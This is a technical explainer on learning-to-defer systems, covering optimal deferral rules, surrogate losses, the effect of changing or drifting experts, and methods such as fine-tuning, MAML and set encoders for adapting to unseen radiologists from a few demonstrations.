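# Deferral Rules That Generalize to Experts Unseen During Training

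## Deferral rules and what goes wrong when the expert changes

A deferral rule determines, case by case, whether a machine answers on its own or passes the case to an expert. Researchers call fitting such a rule from data "learning to defer." It grew out of work on classifiers that may refuse to answer, which goes back to C. K. Chow in the 1950s. In learning to defer, a refused case goes to an expert, so the quality of the final decision depends on who that expert is.

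Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, use the example of a hospital where a technician makes a scan and the system either gives a diagnosis or hands the scan to the radiologist on call. A classifier predicts the diagnosis, and a rejector decides whether to defer. The expert is whoever receives the deferred cases, and can be a person or a machine. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe content moderation in which an algorithm filters the easy posts and human moderators screen the rest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) include among their experts large pre-trained models, which are capable but costly to run.

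To fit the classifier and the rejector, developers usually need to know how the expert answers. One piece of this information, called a demonstration, consists of a case, its true label and the expert's answer.

### The best rule for one known expert

Let $x$ be a case, $y$ its true label (one of $K$ classes) and $m$ the expert's answer. Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's prediction and $r(x)$ for the rejector's decision, with 0 for keeping the case and 1 for deferring it. Mozannar and Sontag score the whole system by the share of cases that end in a wrong answer, whoever gave it:

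$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases and answers. System accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier and the expert together get right, is $1-L$.

The best rule follows from one case at a time. If the system keeps the case, the classifier does best to name the most probable class, and its chance of being right is then $q(x)=\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. If the system defers, the chance of a right answer is the expert's, $a(x)=P(m=y\mid x)$. The smaller expected error wins, so the system should defer exactly when

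$$a(x)\ \geq\ q(x).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a chest scan a 0.72 probability of pneumonia, 0.18 of heart failure and 0.10 of no disease. Radiologist A is right on 90% of similar scans and radiologist B on 60%. The system should defer if A is on duty, since 0.90 exceeds 0.72, but answer "pneumonia" itself if B is. B may still be the better radiologist overall, for example because B reads fractures better, but the rule compares only the chances of being right on this scan.

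Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who beats the best possible classifier, because the expert may see more than $x$. For instance, the expert may see a patient's history that privacy rules keep out of the machine's input.

Asking an expert also takes time and money. Mozannar and Sontag let the designer add a cost $c(x)$ to every deferral, which changes the condition to $a(x)-c(x)\geq q(x)$. At a cost of 0.20, even radiologist A does not get the scan, because 0.70 is slightly less than 0.72. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the same rule for a classifier that is already in place, deferring when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold.

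### Coverage and the deferral budget

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier keeps. It links the two parties' accuracies to that of the system:

system accuracy = coverage × classifier accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × expert accuracy on deferred cases.

If a classifier keeps 80% of cases (its coverage) and is right on 95% of them, and the expert is right on 85% of the cases it defers, the system's overall accuracy is 93%.

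A hospital with one radiologist on call can defer only so many cases, so it may set a deferral budget, the largest share of cases that can go to the expert. A budget of 20% means coverage of at least 80%. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, set a minimum share as well as a maximum. To get coverage of about 40%, they require the expert's share to stay between 55% and 65% during training and penalise the system when it doesn't.

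A budget limits how many cases the rule can defer to the expert. If the expert would beat the classifier on 35 scans out of 100 but may see only 20, the rule should defer the 20 with the largest gap between $a(x)$ and $q(x)$. A new expert can therefore make this selection suboptimal if the largest gaps are now on different scans, even if that expert is no worse than the classifier on any of the 35.

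### Designs for a fixed list of experts

Developers cannot train a neural network directly on an error count, because most small changes to the weights leave the count where it was. They minimise a surrogate loss instead, a smooth objective that they choose so that its minimum yields the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag supplied the first one with that guarantee for deferral with many classes. Their network has $K+1$ outputs: one score for each class and one extra score for deferral. A softmax function turns these scores into positive shares $s_1,\dots,s_K$ and $s_\perp$ that add up to one, and the loss on a training case is

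$$-\log s_y\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp .$$

The first term rewards a large share for the true label. The second rewards a large deferral share, but only on cases the expert got right. Once trained, the system defers when the deferral score is at least as high as every class score.

Mozannar and Sontag also derive the shares that minimise this loss. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the deferral share becomes $a(x)/(1+a(x))$ and the share of class $k$ becomes $P(y=k\mid x)/(1+a(x))$. For the chest scan and radiologist A, the deferral share is 0.47 and the pneumonia share is 0.38, so the system defers. If it had trained on radiologist B's answers, the shares would be 0.375 and 0.45, and it would classify the scan itself.

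The quantity $a(x)$ in these formulas is specific to one person. The network receives only the scan as input, not who is on duty, so whatever it has learned about the expert is stored in its weights. When B replaces A, the network still makes the same decision for a given scan because its input has not changed.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) gives each of $J$ experts a separate deferral output, which makes $K+J$ outputs in all. The rejector now returns 0 to keep the case, or a number $j$ from 1 to $J$ to send it to expert $j$. The best rule keeps the case if the classifier is more likely to be right than every expert, and otherwise sends it to the expert most likely to be right. The paper also gives a "one-vs-all" version of the loss, in which each deferral output passes through its own logistic function and so estimates one expert's chance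 of being right separately from the others.

This design identifies each expert only by the position of their output, so a system built for ten radiologists has no output for an eleventh. Developers can add one, but its weights carry no information about the newcomer until somebody collects that radiologist's answers and trains on them. If developers instead reuse the output of a radiologist who has left, the system treats the newcomer according to the former radiologist's record.

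Two refinements make the design more flexible but still assume a fixed list of experts. Mao and colleagues distinguish single-stage training, which fits the classifier and rejector together, from two-stage training, which takes a finished classifier and fits only the deferral part. In both, the experts are "pre-defined". *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets availability change from one case to the next, as it does when clinicians work shifts. The system ignores the scores of absent experts and chooses among those present. However, it draws the available group from a fixed pool, and each member of the pool has its own row of weights. It can therefore leave experts out easily, but adding someone from outside the pool requires a new row.

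Tailor and colleagues say that when one doctor goes off duty and another takes over, the hospital needs an entirely new system, though they concede that developers could reuse parts of the old one. Retraining still requires new demonstrations, and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) is aimed at settings where collecting them and retraining would cost too much.

### Over-deferral and under-deferral

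A hospital that does not retrain will make two sorts of mistake. Let $a_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the accuracy of the expert on whom developers fitted the rule, and $a_{\text{new}}(x)$ that of the successor. Where $a_{\text{new}}(x)<q(x)\leq a_{\text{old}}(x)$, the system defers a case it should keep. Where $a_{\text{old}}(x)<q(x)\leq a_{\text{new}}(x)$, it keeps a case it should defer. Each such case costs the distance between $q(x)$ and $a_{\text{new}}(x)$ in expected accuracy. For 1,000 scans like the one above, the expected errors are these:

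| Rule fitted to | On duty | Decision | Errors | Errors with the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | defer | 100 | 100 |
| A | B | defer | 400 | 280 |
| B | A | keep | 280 | 100 |
| B | B | keep | 280 | 280 |

A fixed rule only over-defers to a successor who is weaker on every condition, and only under-defers to one who is stronger on every condition. Most real successors are stronger on some conditions and weaker on others, so a hospital should expect both errors at once. The rule defers the same scans whoever reads them, so coverage stays the same and can't be used to detect the problem. Only the expert's accuracy on deferred cases changes, and measuring that requires true labels, which may come late.

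Tailor and colleagues show both mistakes in a small simulation. They drew points from three clusters, two containing a single class each and the third an even mixture of two classes, where the classifier could only guess. They simulated three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and trained an ordinary single-expert system on the average of the three. That system deferred in the same region whichever expert was available. It over-deferred to the 1% expert, who was far less accurate than guessing on the mixed cluster, and under-deferred to the 95% expert, keeping points on which it was guessing. A version whose rejector also received a description of the current expert never deferred to the 1% expert and deferred the whole mixed cluster to the 95% expert.

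The demonstration is clear but stylised. An expert who is right 1% of the time on a two-class problem is unrealistic, since reversing the answers would make them right 99% of the time. Imperfect fitting, and not only the missing description, must account for some of the under-deferral. The three experts average about 59% accuracy, which is better than chance, so even a rule for the average expert should have deferred the whole mixed cluster.

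Single-stage training adds a less visible risk. Mozannar and Sontag recommend fitting the classifier and rejector together so that a classifier of limited capacity can concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. In their illustration, the expert gets every case right in the larger of two groups, and the best classifier, which is limited to a straight boundary, fits that boundary to the smaller group alone. This works well as long as the expert stays. If the successor is poor on the larger group, correcting the rejector alone would not repair the system, because the classifier never learned those cases.

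### Three kinds of change

Tailor and colleagues list some everyday ways the expert can change: a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital fills in during a staff shortage, a new one joins the staff, or a familiar one starts to decline through illness.

In the last of these cases, the expert is known but their skill has changed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies this case by itself and distinguishes it from the arrival of a new expert. Skill can change without illness. The paper cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The best rule keeps its form, except that $a$ now depends on time, so it defers at time $t$ when $a_t(x)\geq q(x)$.

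To measure what a fixed rule loses, Mou and colleagues simulated experts on a ten-class photograph task, using accuracy curves copied from three real annotators over sequences of 50 images. For the annotator whose accuracy fell sharply late in the sequence, the fixed rule reached a system accuracy of 90.38%. A rule with a separate deferral output for each time step reached 93.83%, and one that also tracked the expert's recent hits and misses reached 93.70%. For the other two annotators, the gains were between 0.9 and 2.2 points. Both adaptive rules lowered coverage while the expert was accurate and raised it when the expert tired. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though with 200 answers per person the smallest was indistinguishable from noise.

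Most of that gain came from learning the annotator's curve in advance. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's correctness during use, system accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. The method therefore works well for an expert whose habits the system has already seen, but this result is little evidence of how it would perform with a new one. They leave the drift of a new expert to future work.

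Deferral can also cause the drift. Zhang and colleagues model an expert whose accuracy rises and then falls with the number of cases already read. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day of 162 cases, when 50 would have been typical. In their model, every deferred case adds to the load, so a rule that over-defers in the morning makes the expert less accurate by the afternoon.

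When the expert is a new person, the system has no history to extrapolate from, and what it can do depends on how closely the newcomer resembles the experts it trained on. Tailor and colleagues assume that the training experts and the newcomer are drawn from the same probability distribution, which they call a population of experts. They argue that radiologists who might work at one hospital have had similar training and hold similar certificates. Under this assumption, the newcomer is unseen because none of their answers were used in training, but their pattern of strengths is similar to those of the training experts. A rejector can use this similarity if it receives some description of the expert along with the scan.

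The assumption fails for an out-of-population expert, whose pattern of strengths differs from anything in the training group. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who specialises in classes on which no training expert was strong. Both that paper and *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* report that earlier methods for unseen experts struggle in this situation. A hospital can find it hard to tell the two kinds of newcomer apart on the first day. The stand-in from the neighbouring hospital may have come through the same residency as everyone else, or may have spent ten years reading only bone scans.

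## One deferral rule for a whole population of experts

Tailor and colleagues give the rejector a description of the current expert as a second input and otherwise stay close to the single-expert setup. Most of the theory then carries over with one change, which is that the probability of the expert being right depends on the expert as well as the case.

### Experts as random draws

Write $e$ for an expert. Tailor and colleagues describe how an answer comes about in two steps:

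$$e\sim P(e),\qquad m\sim P(m\mid x,y,e).$$

The expert on duty is first drawn at random from the population $P(e)$. That expert then gives an answer $m$, with probabilities that depend on the case $x$, its true label $y$ and the expert. Sampling is assumed never to return the same expert twice, however many draws are made, so every expert who appears after training is new to the system.

It may seem odd that the answer depends on the true label, which the expert doesn't know. The label stands in for whatever the expert can detect and the machine can't, such as signs in the patient's history. It also lets an expert be better at recognising some conditions than others. Suppose a chest scan has a 0.6 probability of pneumonia, 0.3 of heart failure and 0.1 of no disease. On scans that look like this one, radiologist C recognises 90% of the pneumonias, 70% of the heart failures and 50% of the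 healthy patients. C's chance of being right is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.80. Radiologist D recognises 45%, 30% and 40%, which gives 0.40. In general, with $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$,

$$a(x,e)=\sum_k p_k(x)\,P(m=k\mid x,\,y=k,\,e).$$

The system's error has the same form as for one expert, except that the rejector also takes $e$ as input and the average runs over experts too:

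$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x,e))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x,e)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\big].$$

Since the rejector sees both $x$ and $e$, it can make a separate decision for every pair of case and expert, and the comparison from the single-expert rule applies to each pair. With $q(x)$ still the probability of the most likely class, the system should defer exactly when

$$a(x,e)\ \geq\ q(x).$$

For the scan above, $q(x)$ is 0.6, so the system should defer when C is on duty and answer "pneumonia" itself when D is. The system does not choose who is on duty. In the multi-expert design of Verma and colleagues, the rejector also picks the expert.

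The classifier still receives only $x$. The best answer to a case that is not deferred is the most probable class, regardless of which expert is on duty, so a sufficiently flexible classifier loses nothing by not knowing who the expert is. A classifier of limited capacity does worse because it has to serve both C and D, who get different cases wrong, and can no longer specialise in the cases that one of them gets wrong.

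### The training loss and its minimum

The network has a score $g_k(x)$ for each class and one deferral score $g_\perp(x,\psi_e)$. Here $\psi_e$ is the expert representation, the numbers that stand for expert $e$ in the rejector's input. It might hold facts such as years in practice, or a summary that a second network learns from a few of the expert's past answers. For a training case that $E$ experts have answered, the softmax version of the loss is

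$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big(-\log s_{y,e}\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m_e=y]\,\log s_{\perp,e}\Big),$$

$$s_{k,e}=\frac{\exp g_k(x)}{Z_e},\qquad s_{\perp,e}=\frac{\exp g_\perp(x,\psi_e)}{Z_e},\qquad Z_e=\exp g_\perp(x,\psi_e)+\sum_{k}\exp g_k(x).$$

Each term of the sum is Mozannar and Sontag's loss computed with one expert's answer. All the terms use the same class scores. Only the deferral score, and therefore the total $Z_e$, changes from expert to expert.

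The number of experts may vary from case to case, and two cases may have no readers in common. This matters in a hospital, where no radiologist reads every scan. Verma and colleagues' training set, by contrast, must include every expert's answer to every case. When the number of readers varies, however, a scan with ten readers counts ten times as much in the classifier's training as a scan with one, because the loss sums the experts' terms rather than averaging them. Dividing each scan's loss by its number of readers would remove this weighting without moving the minimum.

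To find that minimum, take one case and one expert and average the loss over the possible labels and answers. Label $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$ and the expert is right with probability $a$, so the expected loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log s_k-a\log s_\perp\;=\;-\sum_k p_k\,g_k-a\,g_\perp+(1+a)\log Z .$$

The factor $1+a$ appears because the class probabilities add up to one and the deferral term contributes another $a$. The derivative with respect to $g_k$ is $(1+a)s_k-p_k$, and with respect to $g_\perp$ it is $(1+a)s_\perp-a$. The expected loss is convex in the scores, so it reaches its minimum where both derivatives are zero:

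$$s_k=\frac{p_k}{1+a},\qquad s_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

These shares add up to one, and since they all have the same denominator, the deferral share is at least as large as every class share exactly when $a\geq q$. For the scan with class probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they are:

| On duty | Pneumonia | Heart failure | No disease | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ($a=0.8$) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.444 | defer |
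| D ($a=0.4$) | 0.429 | 0.214 | 0.071 | 0.286 | "pneumonia" |

Tailor and colleagues' appendix has $1-a$ in the denominators. This must be a misprint, because with C on duty it would give shares of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 4. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) derive the version with $1+a$ for the single-expert loss in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. The misprint does not affect the decision, which depends only on the numerators.

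### One set of class scores for every expert

The class shares in the table differ between C and D, yet the class scores cannot depend on who is on duty. One might worry that the experts pull the class scores in different directions during training. At the minimum they don't. Set

$$g_k(x)=\log p_k(x),\qquad g_\perp(x,\psi_e)=\log a(x,e).$$

Then $Z_e=1+a(x,e)$, and the shares take their best values for every expert at once. This minimizes each term of the sum, and therefore the sum itself. For this scan, the class scores are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 for either expert, while the deferral score is −0.22 for C and −0.92 for D. When a new expert arrives, only the deferral score has to change for each case.

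The multi-expert softmax loss lacks this property because it puts the deferral outputs of all $J$ experts into one softmax, whose denominator at the minimum is one plus the sum of their accuracies. If a hospital employed ten radiologists exactly like C, the pneumonia share would fall from 0.333 to 0.067 and each deferral share to 0.089, although the right decision would not change. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this design also gives a training case more weight the more experts got it right, so a case that six out of eight experts answered correctly counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary classifier training. Such cases tend to be easy, so training neglects the borderline cases, where the choice to defer matters most. The population loss gives every expert a separate softmax, so a correct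 answer at most doubles the weight of that expert's term, and C's shares stay the same however many colleagues C has.

The population loss shares a weakness with the single-expert version. Solving $s_\perp=a/(1+a)$ for $a$ gives $s_\perp/(1-s_\perp)$, which can serve as an estimate of the expert's accuracy. At the minimum of the loss, $s_\perp$ never exceeds one half. But a softmax share can take any value up to one, and above one half the estimated accuracy is more than 100%. Verma and Nalisnick trained a single-expert system on ten classes of photographs with a simulated expert, and 39.4% of the test cases had such impossible estimates. The system may still make good decisions, because they depend only on which score is highest, but a hospital should not use the output to measure a newcomer's skill.

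The one-vs-all version of the loss avoids this by passing each score through its own logistic function. At its minimum, the outputs for the scan are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the classes, and 0.8 or 0.4 for deferral. In Verma and Nalisnick's test, it reduced the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy from 7.58 to 3.01 percentage points, even with the softmax estimates capped at 100%. Tailor and colleagues also give a one-vs-all loss for populations, but they used the softmax version for their main experiments.

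### What a rule for the average expert loses

A system that receives no description of the expert can still account for the population by treating everyone as an average expert, whose chance of being right on a case is the population mean, $\bar a(x)$. Developers can train such a system with the ordinary single-expert loss by replacing $\mathbb{I}[m=y]$ with the fraction of experts who got the case right. If seven out of ten radiologists read a scan correctly, the deferral term for that scan gets a weight of 0.7. The resulting rule defers when $\bar a(x)\geq q(x)$. No rule that ignores which expert is available can do better, so this rule is a fair baseline for Tailor and colleagues' method.

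On a given case, the average-expert rule is right with probability $\max(\bar a,q)$. The adaptive rule is right with probability $\max(a,q)$ for each expert, so its overall accuracy is the mean of $\max(a,q)$ over the population. Since $\max(a,q)$ is never below $a$ or $q$, its mean is never below $\bar a$ or $q$, so the adaptive rule is at least as accurate as the average-expert rule.

Suppose half of the experts are right 90% of the time and the other half 30%, while the classifier is right 65% of the time. The average expert is right 60% of the time, so the average-expert rule never defers and the system scores 65%. The adaptive rule defers when a strong expert is on duty and uses the classifier when a weak one is. It scores 90% half the time and 65% the other half, or 77.5% overall.

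The size of the gain follows from what the average-expert rule does wrong. If it keeps the case, it misses the experts who would have beaten the classifier, and loses the average amount by which they would have done so. If it defers, it loses the average amount by which the weaker experts fall short of the classifier. The gain turns out always to be the smaller of these two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\max(a,q)]-\max(\bar a,q)\;=\;\min\big(\mathbb{E}_e[\max(a-q,0)],\ \mathbb{E}_e[\max(q-a,0)]\big).$$

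In the example, the average excess over the classifier is 12.5 points and the average shortfall is 17.5 points, so the gain is 12.5. With the same two kinds of expert and other classifiers, the accuracies would be:

| Classifier | Average-expert rule | Adaptive rule | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 45% | 60% | 67.5% | 7.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| 65% | 65% | 77.5% | 12.5 |
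| 85% | 85% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The gain from knowing which expert is on duty therefore depends on how much the experts' accuracies differ, and it is zero if every expert beats the classifier or none does. The gain is largest when the classifier is as accurate as the average expert, and then equals half of the experts' mean distance from their average accuracy. For experts who are right 58% or 62% of the time, it is at most one percentage point. Tailor and colleagues likewise expect the two rules to converge as the population concentrates around its average.

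All of this applies to one case at a time, so experts with identical overall records can still differ in ways that matter for deferral. Suppose half of the radiologists are right on 90% of fractures and 30% of lung scans, and the other half have the reverse pattern. If both types of scan are equally common, every radiologist is right 60% of the time overall, but on any single scan half of them have 90% accuracy and half have 30%, as in the example. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would see no reason to adapt to the individual radiologist, and a representation $\psi_e$ that held only overall accuracy would not help it do so.

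An adaptive rule also makes the workload uneven. In the example, strong experts receive every case and weak ones receive none, so coverage swings between 0% and 100% depending on who is on duty. If the hospital has a deferral budget, it will limit deferrals on the days when deferring is most useful.

### The two-dimensional simulation

Tailor and colleagues' small simulation, with experts who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, lets us compare these formulas with a trained system. The data form two single-class clusters, centred at (2, 6) and (6, 2), and an evenly mixed cluster centred at (10, 10). The classifier is linear and can separate the two single-class clusters. The system had 6,000 training points, and its rejector received a summary of 60 demonstrations from the current expert.

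On the pure clusters, a good classifier makes no mistakes, so neither rule should defer. On the mixed cluster, the classifier is right half of the time. The ideal average-expert rule defers every case in that cluster, so its accuracy there is the experts' mean, 58.7%. The ideal adaptive rule uses the classifier when the 1% expert is available and defers to either of the other two experts, so its accuracy is 50%, 80% or 95% depending on the expert, and 75% on average. If the three clusters are equally common, overall accuracy is 86.2% for the average-expert rule and 91.7% for the adaptive rule.

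The trained adaptive system made these ideal decisions in both situations that Tailor and colleagues show, with the 1% and the 95% expert, but the trained average-expert system did not match its own ideal.

The simulation is an easy test of the idea. The whole ideal gain of 16.3 points on the mixed cluster comes from not deferring to the 1% expert, because the best decisions are the same for the other two. The rejector only has to recognise someone who gets nearly everything wrong, which is obvious from 60 demonstrations. Tailor and colleagues also describe no experts in this simulation beyond the three they constructed. The simulation is good evidence that one network can change its deferral region according to which expert is present, but it doesn't test whether the network can do so for an expert whose answers weren't used in training.

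### What consistency promises

Tailor and colleagues prove that both of their population losses are consistent. A surrogate loss is consistent if systems whose expected surrogate loss approaches the minimum also approach the minimum error rate. A developer who minimised the loss perfectly, with unlimited data and a network that could represent any function, would therefore arrive at the rule $a(x,e)\geq q(x)$. A loss that isn't consistent could lead to a worse rule however much data the developer collected.

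Tailor and colleagues' proof assumes the set of all functions, but real networks can represent only a restricted set. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves guarantees that hold within a restricted set, but only for a fixed number of experts. Montreuil and colleagues stress that consistency also doesn't determine how training goes on finite data. Verma and Nalisnick's impossible estimates are an example, since the loss was consistent but the trained network's output often took values that are impossible at the loss's minimum.

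A population of experts adds a further difficulty because the system must generalise to new experts as well as new cases, and experts are scarce. In their image experiments, Tailor and colleagues trained on ten simulated experts. Training on more images would have given the system more information about those ten but none about any other expert. If one radiologist in ten has a particular pattern of strengths, a random sample of ten radiologists has a 35% chance of including nobody with that pattern.

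The proof does not close this gap, because it takes the training experts and their representations as given and minimises the loss for each of them. Some functions give the right deferral score at those ten representations and an arbitrary score everywhere else, and all of these have the same training loss. The score for a new expert is good only if the network varies smoothly with $\psi_e$ and experts with similar representations have similar skills. Both conditions are plausible, but they need to be tested experimentally.

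The representation may also be imperfect. The optimal rule depends on the expert, but the network receives only $\psi_e$. If several experts share a representation, the system can do no better than apply the average-expert rule to that group, using the group's mean accuracy. If all experts share one representation, this becomes the ordinary average-expert rule. Better representations split the population into finer groups, and the system's accuracy moves towards that of the fully adaptive rule.

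The gain from deferring shrinks quickly as the representation becomes less accurate. In the earlier example, experts are right 90% or 30% of the time and the classifier is right 65% of the time. Suppose the representation labels each expert "strong" or "weak" and the label is correct 80% of the time. Experts labelled "strong" are then right 78% of the time on average, and those labelled "weak" 42%. The system defers to the "strong" group and scores 71.5%, about half of the possible gain over 65%. If the labels are correct only 60% of the time, the "strong" group averages 66% and the system scores 65.5%. At 55%, the "strong" group averages 63%, so the system never defers. The representation still carries some information about the expert, but it is useless because it doesn't change any decision.

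The guarantee does not cover an expert from outside the population. The expected loss is an average over $P(e)$, so an expert who could not be drawn from $P(e)$ does not affect it, and a system can reach the minimum however it treats that expert. Strong and colleagues and *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* report that earlier methods fail on such experts, which is consistent with the theorem.

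The population model gives each expert one fixed pattern of skill, so its description of even a familiar expert can become outdated. Tailor and colleagues name experts who change after training as the natural next problem, and Mou and colleagues took it up. Suppose radiologist C provides demonstrations while fresh, before a shift, and the system sets the deferral score for the scan above at −0.22. If C's chance of being right on such scans has dropped from 0.80 to 0.55 by the afternoon, the correct score is −0.60, below the pneumonia score of −0.51. The system should then classify the scan itself, but it will go on sending such scans to C until someone updates C's representation.

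## Adapting to a new expert from a few demonstrations

A hospital could describe a new radiologist to the system with facts such as years in practice, but somebody would have to decide which facts predict skill on which scans. Tailor and colleagues use the radiologist's own answers instead. They suggest that the newcomer make a few warm-up diagnoses before a shift, on old scans whose true labels the hospital already has. These demonstrations form the expert's context set,

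$$D_e=\{(x_b,y_b,m_b)\}_{b=1}^{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of demonstrations. They should be recent, and there should be as many as the expert can provide without it becoming a burden.

A context set is much too small to train a deferral system from scratch. Fifty demonstrations spread evenly over ten classes leave five per class. A radiologist who recognises 90% of pneumonias will identify all five correctly 59% of the time, and one who recognises 70% will do so 17% of the time. If both types of radiologist are equally common, even the best guess from those five answers will be wrong 29% of the time. The system therefore needs some prior knowledge of how experts tend to differ.

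Meta-learning is a way to acquire such knowledge. It fits one model to many related tasks so that the model can handle a new task after seeing a few examples. Here each expert is a task. In its fullest form, meta-learning repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new expert during training. The developer picks a training expert, gives the system a context set from that expert, and computes the population loss on other cases that the same expert answered. Tailor and colleagues try four ways of using the context set. Two change the network's weights for each new expert, and the other two keep the weights fixed and compute an expert representation $\psi_e$.

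### Fine-tuning an average-expert system

The simplest method starts with a system trained for the average expert. When a newcomer arrives, the system takes a few gradient steps on the context set:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\sum_{b=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_b,y_b,m_b).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\ell$ for Mozannar and Sontag's single-expert loss. Each step should move the system away from the average expert and towards the new one.

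The derivative of the loss shows what one demonstration does. Let $c_b$ be 1 if the expert got case $b$ right and 0 otherwise, and let $s_\perp$ be the current deferral share on that case. The demonstration pushes the case's deferral score by an amount proportional to

$$\delta_b=c_b-(1+c_b)\,s_\perp .$$

At a deferral share of 0.444, a right answer raises the score by 0.111 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.444. These changes cancel if the expert gives four right answers for every wrong one, which is the 80% accuracy that a share of 0.444 corresponds to.

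Tailor and colleagues update only the final layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. Let $f(x)$ be the features of a case, the numbers that the fixed part computes from it. Apart from a constant that is the same for every case, the first step changes the deferral score of a new case $x$ by

$$\Delta g_\perp(x)=\alpha\sum_{b=1}^{B}\delta_b\; f(x_b)\cdot f(x).$$

Demonstrations whose features resemble those of the current scan have the most influence. If a radiologist misses a fracture in one demonstration, the system becomes less likely to defer to them on scans that look like it. But the features come from training on the average expert, so they may not be the best ones for telling experts apart.

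It is also hard to choose the number of steps. After too few, the system still treats the new expert as an average one, and after too many, it overfits to the expert's fifty answers. Tailor and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps with two step sizes per dataset, and kept the combination with the lowest validation loss. The steps also update the classifier's final layer, so adapting to a new expert changes the class scores as well as the deferral score, although in the ideal solution for a population the class scores are the same for every expert.

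### Rehearsing the fine-tuning during training

The weights that suit the average expert are not necessarily a good place to start fine-tuning. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed in 2017, looks for starting weights from which a few steps lead to a good rule for any expert in the population. Tailor and colleagues' version repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current rejector weights once for each training expert.
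2. Fine-tune each copy on its expert's context set, with the classifier held fixed.
3. Compute the population loss on a new training case, using each expert's adapted copy for that expert's deferral score.
4. Update the original weights to reduce this loss.

The full version of step 4 would account for how the adapted copies depend on the original weights, which requires second derivatives. Tailor and colleagues use a first-order version that ignores these derivatives and needs less computation.

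Tailor and colleagues' first attempts performed poorly, and they traced the problem to batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and variance of the cases processed together. The original MAML implementation computes these statistics from the current batch even at test time, but they present test cases one at a time. They replaced batch normalisation with a method that needs only one case, both in MAML and in the systems they compared with it, but the replacement lowered classifier accuracy. They also tried a version of batch normalisation designed for meta-learning, but could not get it to work.

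MAML improved deferral, in that the experts were right on more of the deferred cases than under ordinary fine-tuning or the average-expert rule. System accuracy also rose, but Tailor and colleagues attribute this largely to a more accurate classifier. They found it hard to balance the classifier's performance against the rejector's, and used ordinary fine-tuning in their main experiments because it was more stable. Part of the difficulty may be that MAML training adapted only the rejector, whereas their fine-tuning at test time also changed the classifier's final layer. The comparison was also not very thorough. For lack of computing power, they chose MAML's training settings on the most diverse population of experts and reused them for the others, except on one dataset where they reduced the step size because training became unstable.

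### Averaging the demonstrations

A set encoder adapts without any gradient steps. A small network $\gamma$ turns each demonstration into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the expert representation is the average embedding:

$$\psi_e=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r_b,\qquad r_b=\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b).$$

In Tailor and colleagues' main experiments, the image network computes features for the demonstration's image, and a linear layer converts the true label and the expert's answer into numbers. The network $\gamma$ combines these into an embedding of 128 numbers. The rejector takes $\psi_e$ and the current case's features, and returns the deferral score $g_\perp(x,\psi_e)$. Training fits $\gamma$ and the rejector together, so the system learns which aspects of a context set help with deferral. After training, a new expert's demonstrations pass through $\gamma$ once and no weights change.

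The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect an average, and the formula accepts a context set of any size. Averaging can also preserve an expert's accuracy on each class. Suppose $\gamma$ produces two numbers for each class $k$. The first is 1 if the true label is $k$, the second is 1 if the label is $k$ and the expert was right, and each is 0 otherwise. Their averages are the share of demonstrations that belong to class $k$ and the share that belong to it and were answered correctly. Dividing the second by the first gives the expert's accuracy on the class. This takes 14 numbers for seven classes and 86 for 43 classes, so 128 numbers leave room for other information.

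However, the average does not record how many demonstrations went into it. If the hospital entered every demonstration ten times, $\psi_e$ would not change, so the rejector cannot distinguish four right answers out of five from forty out of fifty. If every context set in training has fifty demonstrations, the rejector can learn how much weight to give a record of that length, but it would then give the same weight to a new expert's record of only ten. Strong and colleagues make the related criticism that the learned representation contains no explicit measure of uncertainty.

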